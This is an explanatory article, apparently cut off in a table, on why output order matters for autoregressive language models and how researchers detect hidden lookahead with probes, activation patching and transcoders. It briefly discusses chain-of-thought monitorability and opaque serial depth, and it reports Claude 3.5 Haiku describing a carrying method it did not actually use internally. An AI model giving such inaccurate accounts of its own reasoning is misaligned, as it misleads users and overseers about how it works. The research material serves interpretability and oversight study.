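# Output order and hidden lookahead in autoregressive language models

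## How a language model writes, one token at a time

A large language model writes text in small units called tokens, one at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. Researchers call such models autoregressive, and most of today's chatbots use them. Output order matters because a token can't depend on text the model hasn't written yet. If a format puts a result before the steps that lead to it, the model must carry out those steps without writing them down, find a shortcut, or guess. Unwritten computation about later tokens is usually called lookahead.

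Writing from left to right makes addition difficult because carries move from right to left. In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds digits, 1 and 2, add up to only 3, but the answer begins with a 4 because of a carry that starts in the last column. There, 7 + 5 makes 12, which leaves a 2 and carries a 1. In the middle column, 4 + 5 plus the carried 1 makes 10, which leaves a 0 and carries another 1 to the hundreds column. Someone adding with a pencil works from right to left and writes the 4 last, while a language model writes it first. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) use this sum in *The Lookahead Limitation* to illustrate the mismatch, and two of the small models they tested often got the first digit of such sums wrong.

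### Tokens

A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a group of digits. Before training a model, developers fix its vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. How the vocabulary splits numbers determines how much of the answer to a sum the model must produce at once. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write 402 as three tokens, 4, 0 and 2, while Llama-3-8B writes it as one. Both approaches are common. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and the early Llama models are among those that split numbers into single digits, while the newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models are among those that have a token for every number of up to three digits.

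Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modular Arithmetic* that adding with three-digit tokens and adding with one-digit tokens are different tasks. A model with three-digit tokens must produce the complete answer in a single step, whereas one with one-digit tokens needs only the next digit and can leave the rest for later steps. This makes each step easier in many sums, but it helps less with 147 + 255, because the first digit of the answer depends on both the tens and ones columns, which the model has left for later.

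### The forward pass

To produce one token, the model runs its network once, which is called a forward pass. A lookup table first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then go through a fixed number of layers, 32 in Llama-3-8B. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The network's weights determine how the layers change the vectors. Training adjusts these weights so that the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in a large body of text.

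Almost all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) gives the update as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *i* is the position, *l* the layer, *a* the contribution of attention and *m* that of a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The MLP works within a single position. Attention moves information between positions: it gives each position a set of weights over itself and the positions before it, and mixes in information from their hidden states according to those weights. Positions further right get no weight at all. The network enforces this with a causal mask, which, as *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) sets out, adds minus infinity to the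 attention score of every later position, so that its weight comes out as zero.

Hidden states can hold intermediate results that the model uses but never writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes a sentence about "the capital of the state containing Dallas" with "Austin". They found components of the hidden states that represented Texas on a path between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced these with the components for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step path was only part of the mechanism.

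The hidden states at a position stay the same however the text continues, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from influencing them. The software can therefore compute them once and store what attention needs from them for all later positions to use. This makes the work the model does while reading the prompt available when it writes the answer. The mask also limits what the model can compute at each position. In "147 + 255 =", the hidden states at 147 contain nothing about 255, which comes later, so the addition cannot begin before the second number.

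In Llama-3-8B, much of the computation seems to begin later, at the last position of the prompt. For *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues swapped activations between pairs of three-digit sums without carries to find where the model combines the two numbers. Attention brought the second number to the last position at layer 15 and the first number at layer 16. The MLPs from layer 16 to about layer 24 then computed the hundreds, tens and units largely independently. So at least for these sums, the model encoded the numbers while reading the prompt and added them in the pass that produced the answer.

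Models might also use earlier positions to prepare for tokens further on. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a hidden state might contain information about later tokens. In "pre-caching", a position computes something that is of no use for its own next token but will help later. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. The experiments found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a simple linear predictor on hidden states from Google's Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five places ahead. The predictor relied less on pre-cached features than on those that served the immediate next token. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for most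 readable lookahead in ordinary text, and it is a reason for caution with probes, the small classifiers trained to read facts from hidden states.

A forward pass does most of its work in parallel, but its layers run in sequence because each uses the results of the layers below it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measured the longest chain of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, in which each operation needs the result of the one before. At the maximum text length, this chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models they analysed, with 1 billion parameters, and at most 11,662 in the largest, with 27 billion, while billions of other operations run in parallel.

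One pass is enough for a three-digit sum. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Llama-3-8B got all the carry-free additions right, each in one pass. Longer chains of reasoning may not fit in one pass, and a second pass helps less than it might seem, because information in the network can move up to the next layer or right to a later position, but never back down. If a model completes a result at layer 24 of one position, the next position can use it from layer 25 onwards, but not in its first 24 layers. The result can get back to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token.

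### Sampling and what it makes final

At the top of the network the last hidden state has to become a choice of token. As *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes the procedure, a final set of weights maps the hidden state to one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these single steps:

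$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where the term for each token *x* at place *t* is its probability given everything before it. This is a general rule of probability that holds for any text in any order, so nothing in it prevents a model from giving the 4 in 402 a probability close to one. Whether the network can compute that probability in time is another question.

The software then draws a token according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Baeumel and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their tests of carries, which makes the output nearly the same on every run. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the next forward pass takes it as fixed input, just like the words of the prompt.

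Suppose that after "147 + 255 =" a model with one-digit tokens gives 4 a probability of 60 per cent and 3 a probability of 40 per cent, and the 3 is drawn. The number will now be wrong whatever digits follow. A lower temperature would have made this error less likely, because the network gave the correct digit the higher probability. It would not help if the network had missed the carry and given 3 the higher probability, because the mistake would then be in the forward pass.

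Ordinary language models only append tokens, so they can't change a token they have already written, but they can correct it in later text. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) describes autoregressive generation as having "no mechanism for backward correction" once a token is out, which is true of the token but too strong for the text as a whole. A model can write "302, no, the carry makes it 402", and a human reader will take the second number. This kind of correction fails when the format has no room for it, for instance when only digits are allowed, or when another program acts on the first number it finds. Software around the model can also discard a draft and start again, but then the model is writing a new text. Some experimental models can revise existing text. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Levenshtein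 Transformer and the Insertion Transformer, which can insert tokens into the middle of a sequence. The Levenshtein Transformer can also delete tokens.

### Chain of thought

The model can avoid having to produce the 4 before working out the carries by writing the steps first. If it writes that 7 + 5 is 12, carry 1, that 4 + 5 + 1 is 10, carry 1, and that 1 + 2 + 1 is 4, each pass has to compute only a small step. When the answer is due, the 4 is already in the text a few tokens back, and the model can copy it. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called a chain of thought.

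In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a model's written reasoning as working memory, which stores intermediate results for later steps to use. They argue that information within a single pass through the transformer moves only from earlier layers to later ones, but each written token gets a new pass through all the layers. A model that writes out its working can therefore carry out far more dependent steps than a single pass allows. If a task needs enough of these steps, some of the reasoning has to go through the text.

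Computation inside a pass is different from working written out in tokens, though a model's account of its own work can easily make the two hard to tell apart. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. Their analysis of the network showed that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. It wrote that explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have served as working memory for the sum.

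Developers train many recent models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before the final output. Products often hide this text or show only a summary, so the first token the user sees may be the thousandth that the model generated. If a user asks such a model for 147 + 255 and nothing but the answer, the model may do the carrying in the hidden text and then copy the 4 into its answer. Lookahead within the activations may still have occurred, but the correct answer isn't evidence of it. To test for hidden lookahead, researchers have to know what the model wrote before its answer, which in most experiments means switching the reasoning off.

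Some newer designs loosen the rule that only written tokens lead back to the first layer. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that part of OpenAI's Astra is a looped transformer, in which the same layers run more than once before a token comes out, lengthening the chain of steps within a pass. The added depth seems modest so far. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) proposes a more radical change, feeding the top layer's hidden state back into the input at the next step. This lets an unwritten result reach the first layer again, so the text is no longer the only working memory.

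An ordinary transformer that has written no reasoning first must produce the 4 in 402 from a single pass over the prompt. Unless it gets the 4 by a shortcut or by luck, that pass must establish, somewhere in the model's hidden states, that a carry reaches the hundreds column. If the model writes digit by digit, the pass need not also produce the 0 and the 2. Rhymes, routes, verdicts and any other output that puts the dependent part first raise the same question of what a model must have computed before it writes a token whose correct value depends on a later result.

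## Why some output orders are harder than others

Probability theory does not favour any order of writing. A language model gives a text the product of its next-token probabilities, but as *Thinking into the Future* stresses, left to right is only one of the possible ways to split up the probability of a text. The rule behind the product, the chain rule, works in any order. For a text of two tokens,

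$$p(x_1, x_2) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) = p(x_2)\,p(x_1 \mid x_2)$$

Both products equal the joint distribution, which gives a probability to every complete pair. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Factorization Curse* that a text of *D* tokens has *D*! such factorisations, one for each order of its tokens. The three digits of 402 have six factorisations, and ten tokens have 3,628,800.

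Every output order gives the same joint probability, but as a product of different conditional probabilities, and some of these can be much harder to learn or compute than others. Part of the difference comes from training. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on made-up pairs of keys and values. Models trained from left to right found the value for every new query that supplied a key, but never found the key when the query supplied the value. A model trained to fill in gaps of every size answered all the queries in both directions. A program could answer the backward query by looking the pair up in a table, so the failure came from what the left-to-right models had learned. But some orders are hard however good the training, because one of their steps needs more computation than any model of practical size can do.

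### Two primes and their product

The forum post *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models* compares two similar-looking requests. One asks for two random large primes followed by their product, and the other asks for the product followed by the primes. With small numbers, the first output might be "61, 89, 5429" and the second "5429, 61, 89". Both outputs contain the same information, and they are equally likely if the primes are chosen fairly at random.

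In the first order, the model writes one prime, then another, and then multiplies the two numbers already in the text, so every step is manageable. In the second order, the model writes 5429 first and then has to factor it to find 61. Factoring 5429 is quick, but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to factor a product of two primes with hundreds of digits each. Much of cryptography depends on there being no such method.

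The proof that the second order is hard is short. If an efficient model could write such texts with the right probabilities, anyone could give it a product as if the model had just written it, let it continue, and read off the factors. So if factoring is hard, no such model exists. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a version for texts of the form "The prime factors of *m* are *p*₁ × *p*₂". Above a certain length, the output distribution of any efficient autoregressive model is at least 0.99 away from the correct one, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The result assumes that factoring is hard on average, which is a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography.

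An ordinary program can easily produce the second order by drawing the two primes, keeping them in memory and printing their product first. An autoregressive model, as the forum post puts it, has no place to "store its work" apart from the tokens it outputs. The network computes its stored hidden states from the text, so they can't contain a random choice that the text doesn't reflect.

The argument only rules out drawing fairly from all large products. A model that had memorised 5429 = 61 × 89 and gave that answer every time would still satisfy a user who wants a single example.

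### Early tokens as sums over endings

The primes are an extreme case of something that holds for every text. The probability of a beginning is the total probability of all the complete texts that start that way. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, call this total *Z* and write the probability of the next token *x* after a beginning *b* as a ratio:

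$$p(x \mid b) = \frac{Z(bx)}{Z(b)}, \qquad Z(b) = \sum_{y \text{ begins with } b} p(y)$$

An article's probability depends on the noun that follows, even though the article is written first. Suppose a sentence begins "For twenty years she worked as", and the next two words will be an article and a noun. The noun is "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. "Accountant" and "auditor" need "an", so "an" should get 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and "a" the remaining 0.3. If the software draws "an", the probability of "bookkeeper" falls to zero, "accountant" rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and "auditor" rises to about 0.14. If it draws "a", the noun is certain to be "bookkeeper".

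Summing over three possible endings is easy, but real texts have far too many. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of computing the probability that a text of length *T* ends in the word "love", which requires a sum over roughly |*V*|^*T* sequences, where |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and ten places to fill, that is 10⁵⁰ sequences. No model carries out such a sum, and training instead adjusts the network until one pass gives a usable estimate of the next token's probability. Probabilities for later parts of the text remain hard to compute. In the class of models that *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) analyses, every next-token probability is easy to compute, but finding the most probable complete text can still be hard.

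The network can make this estimate with little computation only if the endings have a pattern it can use. Lin and colleagues constructed a set of texts whose endings, under a common assumption, have no such pattern. Each text is a logical formula followed by a string of ones and zeros that makes it true, such as "(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)" followed by 1101, where 1 stands for true. Checking such a text is easy, but a model that has read only the formula must give the probability that the next digit is 1, which is above zero only if some solution begins with 1.

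For any formula, that one digit can be made to depend on whether the formula has a solution. One way is to add a new first variable, A, and give the model the formula "not A, or the original formula". This new formula always has solutions with A = 0, and it has solutions with A = 1 exactly when the original formula has a solution. So the probability of a 1 is above zero if and only if the original formula has a solution. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is the satisfiability problem, the best-known NP-complete problem. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known efficient method always finds them.

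More training would not remove the difficulty. Lin and colleagues treat the model's parameters as notes prepared in advance with any amount of computation and data. They assume, as most complexity theorists do, that NP-complete problems cannot be solved efficiently even with such notes, provided the notes grow no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Either the parameters or the running time must therefore grow faster than any fixed power of the input length. Lin and colleagues also rule out weaker goals, such as estimating each next-token probability to within a constant factor, or giving nonzero probability to all valid texts and no others.

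These results concern the hardest cases at ever greater lengths. A large enough model could handle every formula up to some fixed length, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of easily checked texts cause the same difficulty. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) proves a result closer to average performance, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Under this assumption, a program can easily generate some texts that every efficient next-token model predicts badly, and the model's excess error grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

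Mazor and colleagues also show that a good next-token model is equivalent, to within two bits, to a good compression scheme that keeps texts in dictionary order. A scheme that doesn't have to keep this order can compress their hard texts to the theoretical minimum. The texts therefore have a pattern, but an efficient model that predicts from left to right can't use it.

Order usually matters much less in ordinary language. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) compared how well models learn to predict the next token and the previous one. They found a small but very consistent difference across languages, model sizes and training times, which they explain partly by computational complexity. Even when the average difference is small, order can matter a great deal for a few tokens, such as the first digit of a sum.

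Cao and Vempala prove that for recurrent networks, which carry a memory from token to token, training only to predict the next token can be enough to get longer stretches right. A trained model of suitable size writes the next *k* tokens so well that no checking program below a given size can tell them from real text. The model size needed grows only polynomially in *k*, but the bound on the running time grows faster than exponentially, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the hardness of factoring.

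### The random draw comes after the forward pass

Apart from rounding differences, a transformer's forward pass always gives the same probabilities for the same text, and randomness enters only when the software draws a token. In the accountant example, the pass before the article therefore can't choose "auditor" at random one time in ten. If it chose "accountant" every time, "an" would get a probability near one and the model would almost never write "bookkeeper". To produce the three nouns in the right proportions, the pass has to keep all of them possible.

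A plan for free text is therefore a range of possible endings, which narrows as tokens are sampled. Sampling "an" rules out one of the three nouns, and the next draw decides between the other two. For a sum, only one ending is possible from the start, because the prompt fixes the answer. Many texts fall between these cases. By the middle of a long passage, the model has sampled hundreds of tokens, and these may have narrowed the possibilities so far that the next pass can compute a single ending.

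The forum post applies the same reasoning to Twenty Questions, with the model answering. Because the model can't pick a random object and keep it secret, before each answer it has to use the transcript to estimate the probability that a random object fitting all the earlier answers would also get a yes to the new question. That is much harder than answering questions about one known object. The post goes too far in concluding that the model can't choose an object at the start. A model could choose a piano whenever it gets the same opening prompt, store that choice in the prompt's hidden states, and read it in every later pass. But it can't choose a piano in one game and a teapot in the next if the two games open with identical text.

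### What a hard order forces

It is partly true that a hard order forces a model to plan ahead. For example, 147 + 252 is 399 and 147 + 253 is 400, so changing only the last digit of the prompt changes the first digit of the correct answer. If a model reliably gets the first digit right in pairs like this, the last digit of the prompt must be affecting the first digit of its answer. We can therefore infer, without looking inside the network, that information about the carry has reached the output.

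The network may have obtained the information needed for the leading digit by adding the columns or by memorising the sum. For a sum like 147 + 255, a rough estimate of the size would also be enough to produce the leading 4. The output order does not guarantee a correct answer.

A correct prediction of the article is even weaker evidence of how the network made it. The correct output is a single number, a probability of 0.7 for "an". A network could compute this by representing the three nouns and adding the probabilities of the two that start with a vowel sound. It could also have learned that phrases like "worked as", in passages about offices and tax returns, usually continue with "an", without representing any noun. Both methods would give the same probabilities, so experiments on "a" and "an" have to examine hidden states.

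A model can also recover from an early choice more easily in free text than in a sum. If it writes "a" by default, it can continue with a noun that fits, such as "bookkeeper", and the reader won't notice that the noun was chosen to fit the article. In a sum, if the first digit is wrong, no later digits can make the answer correct.

A model therefore has four ways to deal with an early token that depends on a later result:

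- It can compute the result inside the forward pass, if the computation fits.
- It can use a learned shortcut, such as a memorised answer or a rule of thumb that is right often enough.
- It can guess, and will sometimes be right.
- It can word the text so that it doesn't commit early, if the format allows. "For twenty years she worked in accounting" needs no article, and an answer that opens with the working puts off the first digit of the total.

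Any of the first three can produce a correct early token, so a single correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Accuracy over many varied examples makes guessing a less likely explanation, and accuracy on examples unlike the training data makes memorisation less likely.

Developers can also let the model write hidden text first. Lin and colleagues show that hidden text makes autoregressive models more powerful if it comes before the visible text, but adds nothing if it comes after, because an efficient pass has already computed the answer's probability without seeing the later text. The forum post suggests having the model write the two primes in hidden text, multiply them, and then show the product. This restores the easy order, so the model doesn't need to factor anything. If the user supplies the product instead, the model does have to factor it, and hidden text only gives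 it more room to try.

### Serial steps and opaque serial depth

Factoring is hard because it takes so much total work. A forward pass can also fail at tasks that take only moderate work, if the steps must be done one after another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions step by step when their outcomes are partly random. A computer can solve such problems in a reasonable time, but under widely held conjectures no shallow network of operations can, however many operations it does in parallel.

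Their measure of this limit, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations, each with at most two inputs. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. Adding *n* numbers has a depth of about log₂ *n*. One of their examples is a small network with one input, two layers of four units and one output. The first layer has a depth of 2, for a multiplication and a simple function applied to the result. The second layer has a depth of 4, because it must also add four numbers, and the output has a depth of 3, for a total of 9.

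The same function can often be computed in several ways, so the definition uses the shallowest one. It excludes networks of operations far larger than the model, because a huge lookup table would make any function look shallow. Finding the true minimum is usually impractical, and the published figures are upper bounds.

"Opaque" refers to what a person can't read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark certain points in the computation as interpretable, normally the tokens, and count only the longest path between two of them. In a transformer, that path is a single forward pass. Its depth grows in proportion to the number of layers but only logarithmically with the length of the text. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations.

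Writing lifts the limit, because the model runs a new pass for each token. The total depth of computation grows with the length of the text, while the longest stretch of computation without readable output is still one pass. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, shows that even simple linear predictors, trained on texts that include the intermediate steps, can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens this takes the function's length complexity. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) proves that feeding outputs back as inputs is enough for universal computation even in networks with random, untrained weights. The proof shows that such computation is possible, but not that a trained model will find the right steps when asked a question.

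The measure also distinguishes designs that look similar from the outside. If a model feeds its last hidden state back into the first layer instead of writing a token, and nobody can read that state, a thousand such steps have about a thousand times the opaque depth of one. If a model keeps unreadable memories from one conversation to the next, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no limit on its opaque depth that depends only on network size and text length.

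Sheffield and colleagues have since made the definition more exact, mainly by fixing which tokens count as readable. The model must have started out from training on human-readable material, its set of possible outputs must not have grown beyond that material, and nobody may have modified it to use the tokens as a code for something else. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(17 + \log_2 S + 4\log_2 d)$$

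where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of the hidden-state vectors and *S* the length of the text, and each logarithm is rounded up to a whole number. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and room for 8,192 tokens, so its depth comes to 32 × (17 + 13 + 48) = 2,496. This can't be compared directly with the Gemma figures, because the two groups allow different basic operations. Among the open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

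These figures are upper limits, and they count arithmetic operations rather than steps of reasoning. One layer of Llama-3-8B uses 78 operations, and a step as small as carrying a 1 may take a whole layer or several. Training can also change how much reasoning a model fits into one pass without changing its depth. Sheffield and colleagues mention work that trains models to combine several written steps into a single pass. A single pass therefore cannot complete a task that needs more serial operations than the limit allows, but for tasks below the limit, only tests without written reasoning can show what a model can do.

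## Detecting hidden lookahead in the choice between "a" and "an"

When a language model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", the correct article alone doesn't show that the model looked ahead to the noun. To test for lookahead, researchers look for the noun in the hidden states at "is", then change those states to see whether the article changes too. The choice of article suits these tests because the model has only two sensible tokens to choose from and the noun comes next.

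### Reading later tokens with probes

The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers run the model on many prompts, save the hidden states at one position, and record what the model writes afterward. They then train the probe to predict this later text from the saved states, without changing the language model. If the probe beats chance on new prompts, the hidden states contain information about the later text.

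Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on hidden states from the prompt alone to predict six properties of the coming response: its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly. The probes beat chance on all six in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including on data sets they had not been trained on. The models' own forecasts were much worse. When asked how many tokens their answer would have, the versions without chat training gave estimates with almost no correlation to the true length, and the chat versions did only slightly better.

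Dong and colleagues call this "response planning", but a prompt reveals a good deal about the response even if the model has planned nothing. A hard maths problem takes more steps than an easy one, so a probe that detects the difficulty can predict the number of steps. A probe can also make inferences that the model has not made. From hidden states that encode only "handles financial records", it could learn to predict "accountant". Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information in the hidden states influences the response.

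Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give an example in which a probe can predict a model's later output even though the model doesn't plan. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could correctly predict from the hidden states at 2 that 8 will come three numbers later. But the model needs only the current number to write the next one, so it doesn't have to represent the 8 until it reaches the 6.

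### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and myopic training

Even if the model uses the information later, it may have computed it to predict the immediate next token. Such information is called a breadcrumb, while pre-caching means computing information only for later tokens. A probe can't distinguish the two because the information is present either way. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* instead measures pre-caching by changing how the model is trained.

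In ordinary training, every position contributes to the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token there. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as position *i* uses them and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position *j*. All positions share the same weights, but writing the sum this way shows where each adjustment comes from. The terms with *j* = *i* improve a position's own prediction. The terms with *j* > *i* change what position *i* computes so that a later prediction improves, and only these reward pre-caching. Myopic training leaves them out. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but training no longer shapes those states for their benefit. If the myopic model ends up with a higher loss than an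 ordinary one, the difference is an estimate of what pre-caching is worth.

To check that the test works, the paper starts with an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position *n*, a small transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$ that is 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = (1 - z_n)\,x_n + z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

With the switch off, the answer is just the number. With the switch on, it is the sum of the sines for the previous ten numbers. The easiest method is to compute and store each sine when its number arrives, so that later positions can add up the results. No position needs its own sine for its own output. The model given ordinary training learned this method, but the model given myopic training did not. With the switch on at 30 per cent of positions, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always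 answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary model stored the sines even when the switch was on at only 1 per cent of positions and about 90 per cent of the sines were never needed. Probes give good evidence here because sin(10*x*) has almost no linear relation to *x*, so a linear probe could not have computed it alone.

On ordinary text, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could use no information from earlier positions reached 5.33. Information from earlier positions therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by about 2.05, and myopic training gave up 0.12 of that reduction, or 6 per cent. In Pythia, a family of open research models, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest tested. The test requires retraining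 the model, so it would be expensive to repeat on much larger ones.

A model can look ahead to choose an article without pre-caching. If the network represents "accountant" at "is", that representation helps it predict the next token, "an", and the model can use it again to predict the noun. In the paper's terms, the representation is a breadcrumb. A small myopia gap is therefore not evidence against this kind of lookahead.

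### Patching

To find out whether a hidden state affects the output, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy a hidden state from one run into the other. For example, they could copy the state at "is" in the sentence about financial records to the "is" in "Someone who heals sick pets is". If the model now writes "an" instead of "a", the copied state contained something that determines the article. But a hidden state also contains the topic, the grammar and much else, so patching is better at showing where the relevant information is than what it consists of.

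In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) patched hidden states between unrelated texts. GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The researchers copied the hidden state at "in" from one layer to the last word of a generic prompt like "Tell me something about". If the model then writes "New York City", that single state held enough information for all three words. Ordinary prompts worked poorly, so they trained ten artificial input vectors to replace the prompt and bring out the information. With these, the model reproduced the second upcoming token in more than 48 per cent of cases, compared with 20.1 per cent for a baseline that used only how often tokens follow each other.

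Accuracy was highest for states from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token is easiest to read from the last layer. Accuracy also depended heavily on the probability the model gave its next token. It was 95 per cent when that probability was above 90 per cent, and 26 per cent when it was below 30 per cent. The method was about as accurate on names as elsewhere, or slightly less so, which suggests that it does not mostly complete long names.

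The 48 per cent is less impressive because Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J-6B had predicted the next token correctly, and because the new text already contained "New" when the model had to produce "York". The experiment shows that one hidden state can make a model write several particular tokens, but not that the model relies on that state in the original text, where it can also read all the other words.

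Hanna and Ameisen used patching to check a result from Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe at the last token of the prompt could predict which of the four most common animals would appear. In Llama-3-8B, which both groups tested, it scored 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's hidden states in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models kept the original animal in more than 70 per cent of cases and switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10 per cent.

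So a probe could read the animal at that position, but that information mostly didn't determine which animal the model wrote. The patch didn't change the earlier positions, and the model may have represented the animal there or worked it out again from the story. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that the words before the animal were usually vague. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but the words before "fox" would fit many other animals.

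### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen therefore define planning by what a representation causes. A model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a token or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that token or concept later, beyond the immediate next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write a context in which the token or concept fits.

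In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the "is" in between would be the same for any capital. In "an accountant", the article depends on the noun. If a representation of "accountant" causes the model to write both words, that is both forward and backward planning, though the model only has to prepare one token of context, the article.

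### Transcoder features

Testing this requires changing the noun in the hidden states while leaving the topic and the grammar alone. Hanna and Ameisen did so with transcoders, auxiliary models that each imitate one of the network's MLPs. A transcoder takes the MLP's input *h*, turns it into a long list of numbers *z*, and rebuilds the MLP's output from that list:

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

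The matrices *W* and vectors *b* are learned, and *f* sets negative numbers to zero. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP's output while keeping nearly all entries of *z* at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and the Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Because only a few features are active at a time, many represent one recognisable thing, such as accountants, whereas a single MLP unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose probability it raises.

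To change a feature, they edit its entry in *z* to get a new list *z′*, then add $W_{dec}(z' - z)$ to the MLP's real output. Setting the accountant features to zero removes their contribution and leaves the rest of that layer unchanged.

Researchers can also use transcoders to trace how features affect each other. If they replace the MLPs with transcoders and hold the attention weights fixed, each feature's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of earlier features, so they can calculate its direct effect on any later feature exactly for a given text. The resulting diagram, called a feature circuit, leaves out how features change the attention weights, and it shows whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct as unexplained error. Researchers need to check the circuit with interventions.

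### Articles and verbs in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models did not write out any reasoning before answering. In each of three tasks, the prompt points to one planned word, and the word before must agree with the planned word.

| Task | Prompt | Next word | Planned word | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
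| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es (The sea animal with eight tentacles is) | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

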